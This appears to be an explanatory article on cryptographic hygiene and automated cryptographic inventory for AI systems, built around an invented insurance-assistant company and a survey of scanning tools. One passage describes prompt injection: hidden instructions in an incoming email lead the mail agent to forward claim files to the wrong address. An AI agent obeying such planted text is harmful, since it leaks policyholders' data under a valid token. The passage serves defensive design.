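# Cryptographic hygiene and automated cryptographic inventory for AI systems

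## What cryptographic hygiene is and which keys AI systems depend on

Cryptographic hygiene is the practice of knowing which keys, certificates, access tokens and algorithms an organisation's systems use, who is responsible for each one and whether it is still secure, and replacing any that are not. AI systems need a good deal of it because a single AI product usually spans a data store, a rented cluster of processors, a model repository, a public web service and, increasingly, software agents that act on other companies' systems, and each part has its own credentials.

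A cryptographic asset is any key, certificate, algorithm, protocol setting or cryptographic library that a system uses. A secret is a value that gives its holder access or cryptographic power, such as a private key, a password or an API key (a string that a program sends with each request so that the service can authorise and bill the key's owner). Many assets, such as certificates and the choice of algorithm, are public rather than secret, but they can still cause harm if they are out of date.

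### Encryption, signatures, certificates and tokens

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext that only the holder of the right key can turn back. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. The usual algorithm is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and a 256-bit AES key has 2^256 possible values, too many for anyone to try them all. Asymmetric cryptography uses a pair of keys, a public key that anyone may have and a private key that stays with its owner. RSA and the elliptic-curve algorithms are the common families. Asymmetric operations are slow, so most systems use them only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the bulk of the data.

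A digital signature hides nothing. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of a file, its hash, and combines that fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the signature, the file and the key all match:

signature = Sign(private key, Hash(file))

Verify(public key, file, signature) = true or false

Changing one byte of a model file makes its signature check fail, so a valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is not evidence that the model behaves well.

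Verification depends on knowing whose public key is being used. A certificate is a signed statement, valid for a limited time, that a public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority signs it, and a chain of such signatures leads up to a root certificate that comes preinstalled with the operating system. When a browser opens a secure web page over Transport Layer Security (TLS), it checks the signatures along the chain, the expiry dates and, ideally, whether the authority has revoked any certificate in it. The server must also sign part of the opening exchange with its private key, so an attacker can't impersonate it with only a copy of its certificate.

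Access tokens carry permission. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance for federal agencies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three types of token: an identity token carries facts about who has signed in, an access token gives access to one particular service, and a refresh token is used to obtain new tokens when the old ones expire. An authorisation server issues the token after authenticating the user or program. The service that receives the token checks its signature, issuer, intended audience and expiry time, then grants or refuses the request.

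Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. API keys work the same way and usually have no expiry date. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the issuer ties the token to a key pair on the client's device and the client must use the private key whenever it presents the token, for instance by signing the request. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot use it, because the log does not contain the private key. *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt et al., 2025), the internet engineering community's advice on the most common protocol for delegated access, lists such "sender-constrained" tokens under the misuse of stolen access tokens. However, an intruder who controls the client's machine can often use the private key without copying it.

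### Six conditions

No standards body has set a single definition of cryptographic hygiene. Microsoft's *Building your cryptographic inventory* uses the phrase twice without defining it, for the general good order that an inventory supports. Official guidance mostly uses the term "key management" instead. The main US text is NIST's Special Publication 800-57. The draft of its sixth revision, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), defines key management as handling a key through its whole life cycle, from generation through storage, distribution and use to destruction. It compares a key to the combination of a safe, since the strongest safe gives no protection once a burglar knows the combination.

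What these texts ask for comes down to six conditions, and an outsider can test each of them for any given key.

1. Sound algorithms and parameters: the algorithm has no known practical weakness, the key is long enough for the life of the data, and a proper random generator produced it.
2. One purpose: the key does one job in one environment, and other environments reject it.
3. A known owner: a named person or team can approve its replacement today.
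4. Protected storage: the key sits where only the programs that need it can use it, and no copies lie in code, logs or chat messages.
5. A limited life: the key has an end date, or a cap on the data it may protect, and someone enforces it.
6. A working way to revoke: the owner can make the key stop working before it expires, and has tried.

The choice of algorithm gets the most attention, but weak algorithms probably cause the fewest thefts. Cryptosense's *Cryptography Inventory* (2020) claims that attackers almost never exploit a weak choice of algorithm and instead exploit mistakes such as poor key management or repeated one-time values. The white paper gives no count, and the company sold inventory tools. But Barker and Barker make much the same point, noting that even with approved algorithms and key sizes, an adversary may be able to get a key by breaking into a system with less time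 and money than a mathematical attack would take. An API key involves no algorithm on the client's side, so the requirement there is only that the key be long and random enough.

There are mathematical and practical reasons to give each key only one purpose. Using a key in two different processes may weaken either one, and the two uses may require the owner to keep the key for different lengths of time. Barker and Barker give the example of one RSA key pair that both decrypts stored keys and signs documents. The owner has to keep the decryption key for as long as the old data matters, but ought to destroy the signing key when its term ends, so a single key cannot meet both requirements. Restricting a key's purpose also limits the damage if it is stolen, provided that the receiving systems enforce the restriction. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount an intrusion in which foreign attackers stole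 a cloud vendor's signing key that should have worked only in the vendor's commercial environment. The vendor's enterprise and government mail systems failed to check this and accepted tokens signed with the key, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency.

Cryptographic assets are hard to change when nobody clearly owns them. *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (2026) describes a 14-month search at one critical-service provider that covered 24,350 endpoints and catalogued 87,200 certificates. For about 40% of the cryptographic assets, nobody could say clearly whether an infrastructure team, an application owner or an outside vendor was in charge, so there was no one to approve downtime, run tests or take responsibility for undoing a failed change. The share could be very different elsewhere, but the same problem arises wherever assets lack a clear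 owner. Barker and Barker accept that a device or a running process may own a key. In that case, they require a human sponsor to generate and replace it.

The strongest common option for storing keys is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates and uses keys without releasing them. A key management service (KMS) similarly holds master keys and encrypts or decrypts on request over a network, so callers never see those keys. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require hardware protection for token-signing keys in any federal system with a moderate or high risk rating. API keys are harder to protect this way because the program has to send the actual string. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Managing cryptographic keys and secrets* (2025), which agencies in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Japan also back, warns that any key or secret in readable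 form in memory can leak through a memory dump or unintended logging.

Barker and Barker suggest using a private signing key for one to three years, and for keys that encrypt stored data they recommend limiting the amount of data instead of setting a date. They call the figures rough orders of magnitude. The limits are based on the fact that someone is more likely to gain improper access to a key within two years than within one, and have little to do with code-breaking. For keys that sign access tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid propose much shorter limits of 30 days where a cloud provider uses the same key for many customers, three months where each customer has its own, and a year for a system on an organisation's own premises. Tokens themselves should last no more than an hour. Where people distribute keys by hand, each change is another chance to expose one. The Australian Signals Directorate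 also says that replacing keys more often does not automatically improve security. It advises organisations to practise the procedure so that an emergency replacement does not fail.

Revocation is the condition that organisations most easily take for granted. Deleting a key from a server's own list is simple, but a signed token is harder to revoke because the receiving service verifies the signature locally, without confirming with the issuer that the token is still valid. Galluzzo and Regenscheid concede that immediate, global revocation is not always possible in such designs. When it isn't, tokens need short lifetimes instead. If a token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, provided the issuer also refuses to renew it.

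Nobody can test any of this for a key they do not know about. Barker and Barker therefore require an inventory of all long-term keys, which should list each key's owner, type, algorithm, length, use and expiry date. It should omit the secret values unless it also serves as a backup. NIST had already added inventory management to the previous revision, which Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* dates to 2020. Peters and Kölbl, who work on security at Google, describe a similar inventory of the company's own keys, which records each key's protection level and business importance and uses software to classify every new key when it is created. Microsoft counts 15 countries, as well as the European Union, that recommend or require such inventories for at least some organisations. Some inventories take the form of a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable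 list for one product or system.

### Three neighbouring practices

Secrets management means storing secrets and delivering them to programs on request, usually through a vault. It meets the storage condition well and may help with limited life. But a vault will store an obsolete 1,024-bit RSA key as securely as a good one, and it doesn't track the protocol settings on a web server or the algorithms inside a library.

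Certificate management means issuing certificates, tracking their expiry dates and renewing them in time. Failures are highly visible. For example, Cryptosense cites an expired certificate in an Ericsson network product that left millions of mobile users without service for hours. Most credentials in an AI system have no certificate, however, and even for those that do, a dashboard that shows no certificate problems can mislead. A certificate authority may renew a certificate with the same public key, so a new certificate can belong to a private key that is years old. Barker and Barker forbid successive renewals that extend beyond the key's permitted lifetime.

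Preparing for quantum computers is the practice most often confused with hygiene, because it is why many organisations start an inventory. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the elliptic-curve algorithms, and post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of algorithms designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. Moving to PQC addresses only the first of the six conditions. A company could finish the move and still have a five-year-old API key in a public code repository. The move also depends on hygiene. In *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability*, every certificate relied on RSA or elliptic curves, but the biggest obstacle to replacing them was missing owners. Peters and Kölbl argue that an inventory built as a one-off quantum project leaves an organisation unsure what to do next, and that it should be part of permanent key management.

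### The keys of an invented AI service

Consider an invented company, Marlow, which sells an assistant to property insurers. The assistant reads claim files, drafts replies to policyholders and books repairs.

Every night, a collector program gathers data for Marlow. It connects to each insurer's document service over TLS, checks the insurer's certificate and presents an API key that the insurer issued. It then writes the claim files to cloud storage. The storage service encrypts each file with a data key and then encrypts that data key with a master key in the key management service (KMS), an arrangement known as envelope encryption. The master key never leaves the KMS, so a thief would target an account with permission to decrypt with it.

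For training, Marlow downloads an openly available model from a hosting platform, using a token tied to its account there, and adapts it to insurance claims on rented processors. A scheduler starts several hundred jobs a week. Each job must read claim files and write checkpoints (intermediate copies of the model). The cloud provider gives each job a short-lived token based on where and how it runs, a method called workload identity. Engineers log in to the cluster with personal key pairs over SSH, the standard protocol for remote access to servers.

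Marlow encrypts and signs the finished model file before storing it. Before a production server can run the model, its processor must produce an attestation, a signed statement about the code and firmware it is running. The KMS decrypts the model's data key only if the attestation passes verification. The server then checks Marlow's signature on the file and loads the file only if the signature is valid.

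The live service has a TLS certificate from a public certificate authority. Insurers' programs authenticate with API keys that Marlow issues, while their staff sign in through an identity service that signs a token for each session. Marlow's own model handles most requests. For long documents, the service calls models from two outside providers through an AI gateway, a service that holds keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them.

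Finally, a claims adjuster allows the agent to use her mailbox, and the mail provider issues an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts for weeks. The agent reads incoming messages, decides what to do and writes to repair firms in her name.

| No. | Stage | Asset | Usual form | Who issues it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data collection | Insurer's API key | Random string, bearer | The insurer | Download claim files as Marlow |
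| 2 | Data collection | Master key for stored data | AES-256, inside the KMS | Marlow, through the KMS | With permission to call it, decrypt every stored file within reach |
| 3 | Training | Hosting-platform token | Random string, bearer | The hosting platform | Read private models; with write permission, replace them |
| 4 | Training | Training job's cloud token | Signed token, bearer, about an hour | The cloud provider | Read training data and overwrite checkpoints until expiry |
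| 5 | Training | Engineer's SSH key | Ed25519 key pair | The engineer; an administrator approves it | Log in to the cluster and collect other secrets there |
| 6 | Model storage | Model encryption key | AES-256 data key | Marlow, through the KMS | Decrypt a copied model file |
| 7 | Model storage | Model signing key | ECDSA P-256 key pair | Marlow | Sign an altered model that production servers accept |
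| 8 | Serving | Processor's attestation key | Key pair inside the chip | The chip maker | Pass off an unsafe machine as a trusted one and obtain the model key |
| 9 | Serving | TLS private key and certificate | ECDSA or RSA key pair | Marlow makes the key; a public authority signs the certificate | Impersonate the service to anyone whose traffic the thief can redirect |
| 10 | Serving | Customers' API keys | Random strings, bearer | Marlow | Use the assistant at an insurer's expense and read what it returns |
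| 11 | Serving | Model providers' keys in the gateway | Random strings, bearer | The outside providers | Run expensive models on Marlow's account |
| 12 | Serving | Sign-in token signing key | RSA or ECDSA key pair | Marlow's identity service | Forge a session for any user |
| 13 | Agent | Mailbox access and refresh tokens | Bearer tokens | The mail provider, after the adjuster consents | Read and send mail as the adjuster, and keep renewing access |

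Six of the thirteen rows are bearer credentials, which anyone can use after a single leak. The other seven vary widely in how much their loss exposes. Losing row 10 affects one insurer at a time, whereas losing row 12 opens every account to forged sessions that look genuine. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect for this reason. Losing one credential can also expose others. An intruder with the engineer's SSH key may find the gateway's keys in a configuration file on the same cluster, and the provider's bill may be the first sign of the intrusion.

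### What is unusual about AI systems

Much of the table would look familiar to any software company. Four things would not, at least in this degree.

Commercial model providers charge for usage through the key, and that usage is expensive. A stolen key is therefore useful to anyone, whereas most stolen credentials are useful only to someone who wants the particular data behind them. The thief can run their own work on the key or sell access to it, and the victim pays for each request. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and it makes a spending cap on the key nearly as important as an expiry date.

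AI development also runs on large numbers of short jobs. Official guidance suggests key lifetimes of months or years, while one of Marlow's training jobs may last forty minutes on a machine created that day. No administrator can give each job its own key by hand. The easy alternative is one permanent key that every job shares, but this fails several conditions of cryptographic hygiene because the key has many purposes and no obvious owner, and revoking it would stop all the work in progress.

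A thief can copy the model file, the result of an expensive training run, in hours. Revoking or replacing keys, the usual remedy for a lost credential, does not help after the theft, because whoever holds the decrypted weights can run the model with no further contact with Marlow. Rows 6 to 8 therefore have to work before a theft.

Agents are the hardest case, because a program that chooses its own actions can misuse a credential that nobody has stolen. A conventional mail integration sends the messages it was programmed to send, but Marlow's agent composes its own, partly in response to text from strangers. A message with hidden instructions could lead it to forward a claim file to the wrong address, and to the mail provider, this would look like a permitted action with a valid token. Fierce Network reports that Galluzzo expects agents to multiply the number of non-human identities. He also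 asks how an agent's permissions trace back to the person who set the task, and when the system should stop and ask a human, both of which are still design problems. For now, the scope of the agent's token limits what it can do, and the adjuster who clicked "allow" probably gave it access to her whole mailbox.

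## Finding algorithms, certificates and keys automatically

Marlow's thirteen assets were easy to list because the company is fictional. A real company has to find its keys, certificates and algorithms in code, servers and accounts that many people set up over many years. Software can do most of the searching, and the available tools use six methods. Each method examines a different kind of evidence, so an inventory usually needs several.

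| Method | Takes in | Reports | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning source code and configuration | Program text, server settings, key and certificate files | File, line, algorithm, often the key size | Values set while the program runs; software that comes without source code |
| Reading dependency lists | Names and versions of installed packages | Which cryptographic libraries are present | What any program does with the library |
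| Analysing compiled programs | Executable files | Algorithms, recognised by function names or constants | Keys, settings, and whether the code ever runs |
| Observing network handshakes | Recorded traffic, or replies from open ports | Protocol version, cipher suite, server certificate | Stored data; where the private key sits |
| Logging inside libraries | Calls that running programs make | Algorithms and key sizes in actual use | Code that did not run; libraries without logging |
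| Querying cloud and certificate services | The services' own records | Keys and certificates, with dates | Anything made outside the service |

Separate scanners look for API keys and passwords.

### Source code and configuration

Source code is the usual starting point because it gives the exact place to make a change. The simplest scanners compare each line with text patterns. A pattern such as "md5" is quick to write and works in any language, but it also matches comments, test files and dead code. More careful scanners first parse the file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program in which every function call appears with its name and arguments. Data-flow analysis goes further and follows values from one variable to another. Consider two lines of Python:

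```python
size = 1024
key = rsa.generate_private_key(public_exponent=65537, key_size=size)
```

A program's syntax tree may show that it creates an RSA key but give the key length only as a variable, such as `size`. Data-flow analysis can trace `size` back to its value, for example 1024 bits, which is too short. *Cryptoscope* (2025) describes a scanner that starts from each call to a cryptographic library and traces its arguments backwards in this way. The scanner also groups related calls, because a single encryption often takes several calls in a fixed order.

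Configuration is easier to scan. A web server's settings file lists the protocol versions the server permits, so searching for text patterns is usually enough. Certificates and key files have standard formats that a parser can read directly.

Source scanning misses details that are not in the program text, such as a key length set by an environment variable on the server. It also shows what developers wrote, which may differ from what the build process shipped. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) recounts that Zhang and colleagues compared six scanners for Java and found that developers often reject the alerts because too many are false alarms. Most of those scanners look only for known mistakes. An inventory has to include sound uses as well, because an algorithm that is sound today may need replacing later.

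### Dependency lists

Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, record what they installed and in which version. Reading this record takes seconds and shows whether a system contains, for example, OpenSSL, a very common cryptographic library. The version numbers also reveal known flaws. But the record does not show how programs use the library. *From SBOM to CBOM*, an article by the vendor Minimus, gives the example of a component list that includes OpenSSL but does not show whether the software uses short RSA keys or the obsolete MD5 hash.

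The records are also incomplete because developers copy source files from other projects or compile libraries into their own programs, and the package manager lists neither. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticises earlier tests of list-making tools on these grounds. One test counted only what package managers list as components, so a tool could score well while missing everything else. According to the paper, nobody had settled what a component is before running the tests.

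### Compiled programs

Much software arrives only in compiled form. Developers usually strip out the function names, and they often link libraries statically, which copies the library's code into the program and leaves no separate dependency to find. A scanner that searches for names then finds nothing. Constants remain, however, and for about twenty years analysts have recognised AES in compiled programs by its substitution box, a fixed table of 256 bytes.

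Bin Junaid (2026), in *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries*, applied the idea to ML-KEM, a standard post-quantum algorithm for agreeing on a key. ML-KEM does its arithmetic with remainders after division by 3329, and most implementations store a table of 128 powers of 17:

table[i] = 17^BitRev7(i) mod 3329

BitRev7(i) reverses the seven binary digits of i. For i = 1, the digits 0000001 become 1000000, which is 64, and 17^64 leaves a remainder of 1729. The table therefore begins 1, 1729, 2580, 3289. Bin Junaid's tool, Kestrel, moves a window across the file's data and counts how many of the table's 128 values occur in the window, in any order. It reports a match if it finds 32 or more.

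Bin Junaid scanned 6,224 files in two program directories of a Linux system in about ten minutes. Files without ML-KEM scored at most 27, and 24 files scored the full 128. One directory was a link to the other, so the 24 files were really twelve programs, and the scan probably covered about 3,100 distinct files. The twelve included the `ssh` program for remote login and the container tools docker and containerd, which start many AI jobs. The ML-KEM code in the container tools came from Go's standard library, so the projects' developers had probably not chosen it.

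The method also exposes false claims. A test program that advertised ML-KEM in its text but used older cryptography scored zero. But Kestrel missed two working ML-KEM programs, one that computed its table at start-up and one in which Bin Junaid had scrambled the stored values. RSA has no comparable table, so finding it in a stripped program requires other techniques. QED, a 2024 tool that searches compiled programs for algorithms a quantum computer would break, looks for the names of library functions and does not cover statically linked code.

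### Network handshakes

When two programs open a TLS connection, the client offers protocol versions and cipher suites (combinations of algorithms), and the server picks from the offer. These opening messages travel unencrypted, so a monitor on the network can record the choice without access to either machine. In TLS 1.3, the server then encrypts its certificate, so a passive monitor cannot read it. An active scanner can still read it by connecting to the port itself. The open-source tool *CBOM Lens*, for instance, uses the port scanner nmap to detect TLS and SSH services.

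Unlike configuration files, handshakes show what systems actually negotiate. But Löw (2025), the head of a German inventory company, points out in the slides *Cryptographic Discovery and Inventory* that monitoring handshakes gives only an outside view, so finding the device and private key behind a certificate takes extra work.

Scanning the machines themselves fills that gap but produces far more data. Löw gives 200 to 20,000 certificates for a Linux device and at least 80,000 for a Windows device. His highest count is 369,000 certificates and keys on one Windows 10 machine. Most of these presumably came with the operating system and applications. The owner cannot replace those, and someone has to filter them out before the list is useful.

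### Logging inside cryptographic libraries

A probe is a marked point in a program that does almost nothing until a monitoring tool attaches to it. If a cryptographic library contains probes, an administrator can record which algorithms programs request from it as they run. *Cryptographic Auditing Event Format and Probes* (Ueno, 2026), a Red Hat proposal that is not yet a standard, defines a common format for these records.

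The library opens a "context" for each operation and attaches named values to it. In Ueno's example, a client starts a TLS handshake, and the log receives one context with the protocol version 0x0304 (TLS 1.3). A second context inside it records a signature check, with the algorithm code 0x0804 (RSA with SHA-256) and a key length of 3,072 bits. The design keeps private keys, session keys and message contents out of the log.

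The nesting helps distinguish safe from unsafe uses of an algorithm, which many source scanners cannot do. SHA-1 is unsafe in a digital signature but harmless as a quick fingerprint of a file, and the function call looks the same in both cases. A log that places the call inside a signature check shows which use it is. Red Hat had already used probes for this purpose. *Instrument with USDT probes related to SHA-1 deprecation*, a patch submitted by the Fedora contributor asosedkin in April 2022, added probes to OpenSSL so that administrators could find remaining SHA-1 signatures without breaking the programs that make them.

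Logs cover only code that runs during recording, so a yearly key-recovery job may never appear. The library must also have the probes. Users of the *crypto auditing* project, which collects these events, have to build GnuTLS from a development branch. Attaching to a library's ordinary functions instead takes separate work for each library. In *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF*, the monitoring company Coroot explains that its OpenSSL approach did not carry over to the Rust language's TLS library, which never reads or writes the network connection itself. Ueno also warns that a malicious library could leave out events or invent them.

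Red Hat's *Dynamic Discovery via Runtime of Cryptographic Usage (support PQC)*, a feature request for its container-security product, proposes using run-time evidence to complement static scans. The feature would show which pod (a group of containers that run together) is actually using a given kind of cryptography.

### Cloud and certificate services

The easiest keys to find are those a service already records. A cloud KMS lists its master keys through an API, usually with their algorithm and creation date, and a certificate manager lists the certificates it issued. Public certificate authorities also enter web certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, which anyone can search by domain name. Marlow could use these logs to find a certificate ordered years ago for a forgotten project.

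Such queries put no load on running systems, but Löw notes that the result is only as good as the databases behind it. A query covers only the accounts the security team knows about. The public logs do not show which server holds a certificate. With envelope encryption, the KMS typically lists the master key but keeps no list of the data keys it has protected, so a search of the KMS alone would not find the key to Marlow's model file. Peters and Kölbl's inventory at Google avoids part of the search by classifying keys when software creates them. This works only for keys made through the company's own systems.

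### One scanner in detail

Published tools rarely come with enough information to judge them. An exception is the source scanner Crypsy, which Näther and Hirsch released with its rules and test data (*Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, 2026).

Näther and Hirsch sort cryptographic assets into three categories according to what the content does. Material is private keys, seeds and other secret values. Artifacts are structured files that a program can parse, such as a certificate with its issuer and expiry date. Invocations are the places where code, settings or dependency files select or call cryptography. They added the material category after finding that secret values fitted neither of the other two in their first version. Because the content determines the category, a `.pem` file is an artifact if it holds a certificate and material if it holds a private key.

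A scan has four phases:

1. Rule loading. Crypsy reads 148 discovery rules and 66 assessment rules from a separate repository, so maintainers can add a library without changing the scanner.
2. Discovery. Crypsy collects the files and picks a technique for each kind. It parses key and certificate files, builds syntax trees for source code, matches text patterns in settings and reads dependency files. It then converts every finding into a common form, a "component".
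3. Assessment. Crypsy checks each component against two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records specific flaws in specific products. A server that permits TLS 1.0 can trigger a CWE entry for an outdated protocol and a CVE entry for the BEAST attack on it.
4. Export. Crypsy writes the components, their locations and the warnings to a CBOM.

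Näther and Hirsch built a collection of files with 197 known occurrences of cryptography to test Crypsy. It reported 150 occurrences, of which 130 were correct. Precision (P), the share of reports that are correct, was 130/150 = 0.87. Recall (R), the share of known occurrences that it found, was 130/197 = 0.66. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.75.

| Category | Known occurrences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
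|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 17 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Artifacts | 14 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Invocations in Ruby | 78 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Invocations in Go | 70 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Invocations in configuration | 18 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| All | 197 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The counts for the artifact and configuration rows do not add up. For artifacts, the paper reports seven found and two missed out of 14. The errors cancel in the total, but those two rows are less reliable.

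Of Crypsy's 67 misses, 43 come from how the benchmark counts and 24 are real. In Ruby, a program creates a cipher object and then calls several methods on it. Crypsy reports the object once, at its creation, while the benchmark counts each method call. The rest of the 43 come from overlapping rules for single configuration lines. Recall rises to 0.84 without these 43 misses, and to 0.96 when counting whole components, of which Crypsy missed 2 out of 48. The component figure is probably the right one for planning replacements, since a developer who replaces a cipher will visit all its calls anyway. Crypsy also produced 21 of the 23 CWE and CVE warning labels that the benchmark expected, plus 13 that it did not expect.

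Näther and Hirsch also ran the source scanner from IBM's *CBOMkit*, an open-source toolset for making CBOMs, on the Go part of the collection. Crypsy found 62 of the 70 occurrences (F1 score 0.92) and CBOMkit found 38 (0.66). Part of the gap arises because CBOMkit's Go rules cover only the standard library, excluding its certificate package. On the 55 occurrences within that scope, Crypsy scored 0.83 and CBOMkit 0.72, though CBOMkit had slightly better precision. CBOMkit's apparent false alarms were all extra labels on lines that did contain cryptography. Näther and Hirsch wrote both Crypsy and the benchmark, so the smaller gap is the fairer comparison, and even that needs independent replication.

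They then used Crypsy to scan ten services that they run themselves, including GitLab, Mastodon, the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database. It processed 57,610 files in just under six minutes and reported 370 components. A manual review of all 370 found no wrong detections, although 43 came from test files.

Crypsy also found every asset on a list that Näther and Hirsch had made by hand. They say that this 100% is not true recall. A person making such a list records the assets that are easy to notice, and a scanner tends to find those too. Suppose the services contained 600 assets and the list had 50. A scanner that found those 50 and 320 others would score 100% against the list despite finding only 62% of all the assets, because the list leaves out the 230 that both the person and the scanner missed.

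Of the 370 components, 91 carried at least one weakness warning, but only about 30% of the warnings called for action. If that share holds for components, about 27 needed work and someone had to read and dismiss the other 64. Crypsy does no data-flow analysis, so it cannot distinguish hashing a password, which calls for a special slow algorithm, from hashing a file path to make a cache label. Its weak-hash rule flags both, and in these services the harmless kind was far more common. Warnings about random number generators had the same problem. Warnings about settings, such as an obsolete TLS version, always called for action, because a bad setting is wrong whatever data passes through it.

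All these results concern Ruby, Go and common configuration files. Crypsy's table of file types includes Python files, but its rules cover no Python library. Näther and Hirsch describe Python, Java, C and C++ as "not yet demonstrated".

### A disabled certificate check, step by step

Disabled certificate checking was among the three most frequent weaknesses in the ten services, and it is as easy to write in Python as in Ruby or Go. Suppose that one of Marlow's insurers uses a certificate from its own private authority. Marlow's nightly collector rejects the certificate, and an engineer in a hurry makes the error go away:

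```python
reply = requests.get(url, headers={"X-API-Key": key}, verify=False)
```

`requests` is a popular Python library for web requests, and `verify=False` makes it accept any certificate.

Bandit, an open-source Python scanner, parses source files and finds calls to `requests.get` that set `verify=False`. A text search would also match a comment warning against this setting. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), a study of Python code written by language models, pairs Bandit with CodeQL because Bandit looks for common insecure patterns and CodeQL follows information through the program. If the code instead used `verify=settings.check_tls` and set that value to `False` in another file, Bandit's pattern would not match, but data-flow analysis might still find the value. If the value came from the server's environment, neither tool could determine it from the code.

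In Näther and Hirsch's scheme, the line is an invocation because it configures a protocol and contains no certificate or secret value (the variable `key` only refers to one). The component would record a TLS client connection with certificate checking turned off, along with the file and line number.

The matching catalogue entry is CWE-295, improper certificate validation. Näther and Hirsch count this weakness as actionable wherever it occurs, which is a little too strict, since a test that connects to a server on the same machine does no harm. The weakness is serious in Marlow's collector because the program no longer checks who is at the other end of the encrypted connection. An attacker who can redirect the traffic could present any certificate, collect the insurer's API key and send back forged claim files.

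Other discovery methods would probably report this connection as healthy. A network monitor would record TLS 1.3 with a strong cipher suite. A log in Ueno's format would contain a successful signature check, because the client still confirms that the server holds the private key for the certificate it presented, although it no longer checks whose certificate it is. Giving `requests` the insurer's root certificate, with `verify="insurer-root.pem"`, fixes the problem.

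### Python, notebooks, GPU libraries and container images

CBOMkit would not have found that line. Its source scanner covers only one Python library, pyca/cryptography. IBM puts its coverage of that library at 100%, but that figure describes the breadth of the rules, not their measured accuracy. The newer support list in CBOMkit's *sonar-cryptography* adds Go but no more Python libraries, so the scanner does not cover calls through `requests` or Python's built-in `hashlib` and `ssl` modules. Näther and Hirsch tested CBOMkit only on Go, so their scores are weak evidence of its accuracy on Python.

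The cdxgen generator from CycloneDX, the project behind a common CBOM format, makes CBOMs for Java and Python projects. Mondoo, a security company, advertises detection across 15 languages, including Python. The number of languages a tool supports doesn't show how accurate it is, and Python is hard for any scanner to analyze because a program can choose which function to call while it runs.

Scanners can miss code in notebooks, which are files in which researchers mix code, results and notes. A good deal of AI work starts in one. A notebook stores its code as text inside a JSON file with the extension `.ipynb`, so a scanner that selects `.py` files skips it. Neither IBM's list of supported languages nor Näther and Hirsch's list of file types includes notebooks. Converting each notebook to an ordinary Python file before the scan solves most of this problem, but the saved file does not contain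 code that somebody ran and then deleted.

Vendors ship many GPU libraries only in compiled form, so source scanners cannot analyze them, and a dependency list gives only a name and a version. The remaining option is to analyze the compiled files, but the evidence for this method does not cover GPU libraries. Bin Junaid's files came from the standard program directories of one Linux system, where such libraries are not normally installed. GPU libraries may also contain little cryptography to find. Those that move data between GPUs during training generally do not encrypt it, and a tool that records only the cryptography it finds will not report that encryption is missing.

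Container images have better tool support. An image is a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. IBM Research's *CBOMkit-theia* searches an image for certificates, keys and other secrets. It also reads OpenSSL settings and adds the permitted protocols and cipher suites to the cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM). It does not scan source code, and IBM Research recommends a separate scanner for that. *CBOM Lens* also reads images from Docker and Podman.

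Programs that a company compiles itself are the main gap. DevGuard's *Container SBOM Security Scanning Workflow* warns that a standard scan with Trivy, an open-source image scanner, may list the operating system's packages but miss a custom program and everything built into it. AI container images have a similar problem, because Python packages often include their own compiled libraries. For example, the prebuilt Linux packages of pyca/cryptography contain their own copy of OpenSSL. An image can therefore contain two copies of OpenSSL, and the settings file that the scanner reads may apply to only one.

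For now, a company like Marlow would need to run Bandit or CodeQL on its Python files and converted notebooks, use an image scanner to find certificates and key files, port-scan the live service, and query the KMS. These steps would leave its GPU libraries mostly unexamined.

### Language models as detectors

Handwritten rules need constant upkeep, and a large organisation may have tens of thousands of packages that nobody has reviewed. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do a first sort. They took 65,295 Fedora Linux packages, gave each model a package's name, description and direct dependencies, but no code, and asked whether the package was relevant to cryptography. They used five small models that run on a company's own machines, so that no internal package list had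 to be shared outside the company, and counted a package as relevant if at least three models classified it that way.

All five models gave usable answers for 63,529 packages. Hirsch and colleagues checked 390 of these by hand, 65 for each possible number of yes votes from zero to five. In the first round, the majority vote reached an F1 score of 0.72, below the 0.77 of Llama 3 alone. They then rewrote the prompts for each model, repaired badly formatted answers and queried the models again where necessary. The majority vote's F1 score rose to 0.86, higher than that of any single model, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.78. Larger online models, all since superseded, had scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the same packages with the original prompt.

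Voting helps less than the number of models suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The number of independent votes that n models are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their answers. Hirsch and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.52, so five models were worth 5/3.1, or about 1.6 independent votes. At this correlation, even a very large number of models would be worth only about two.

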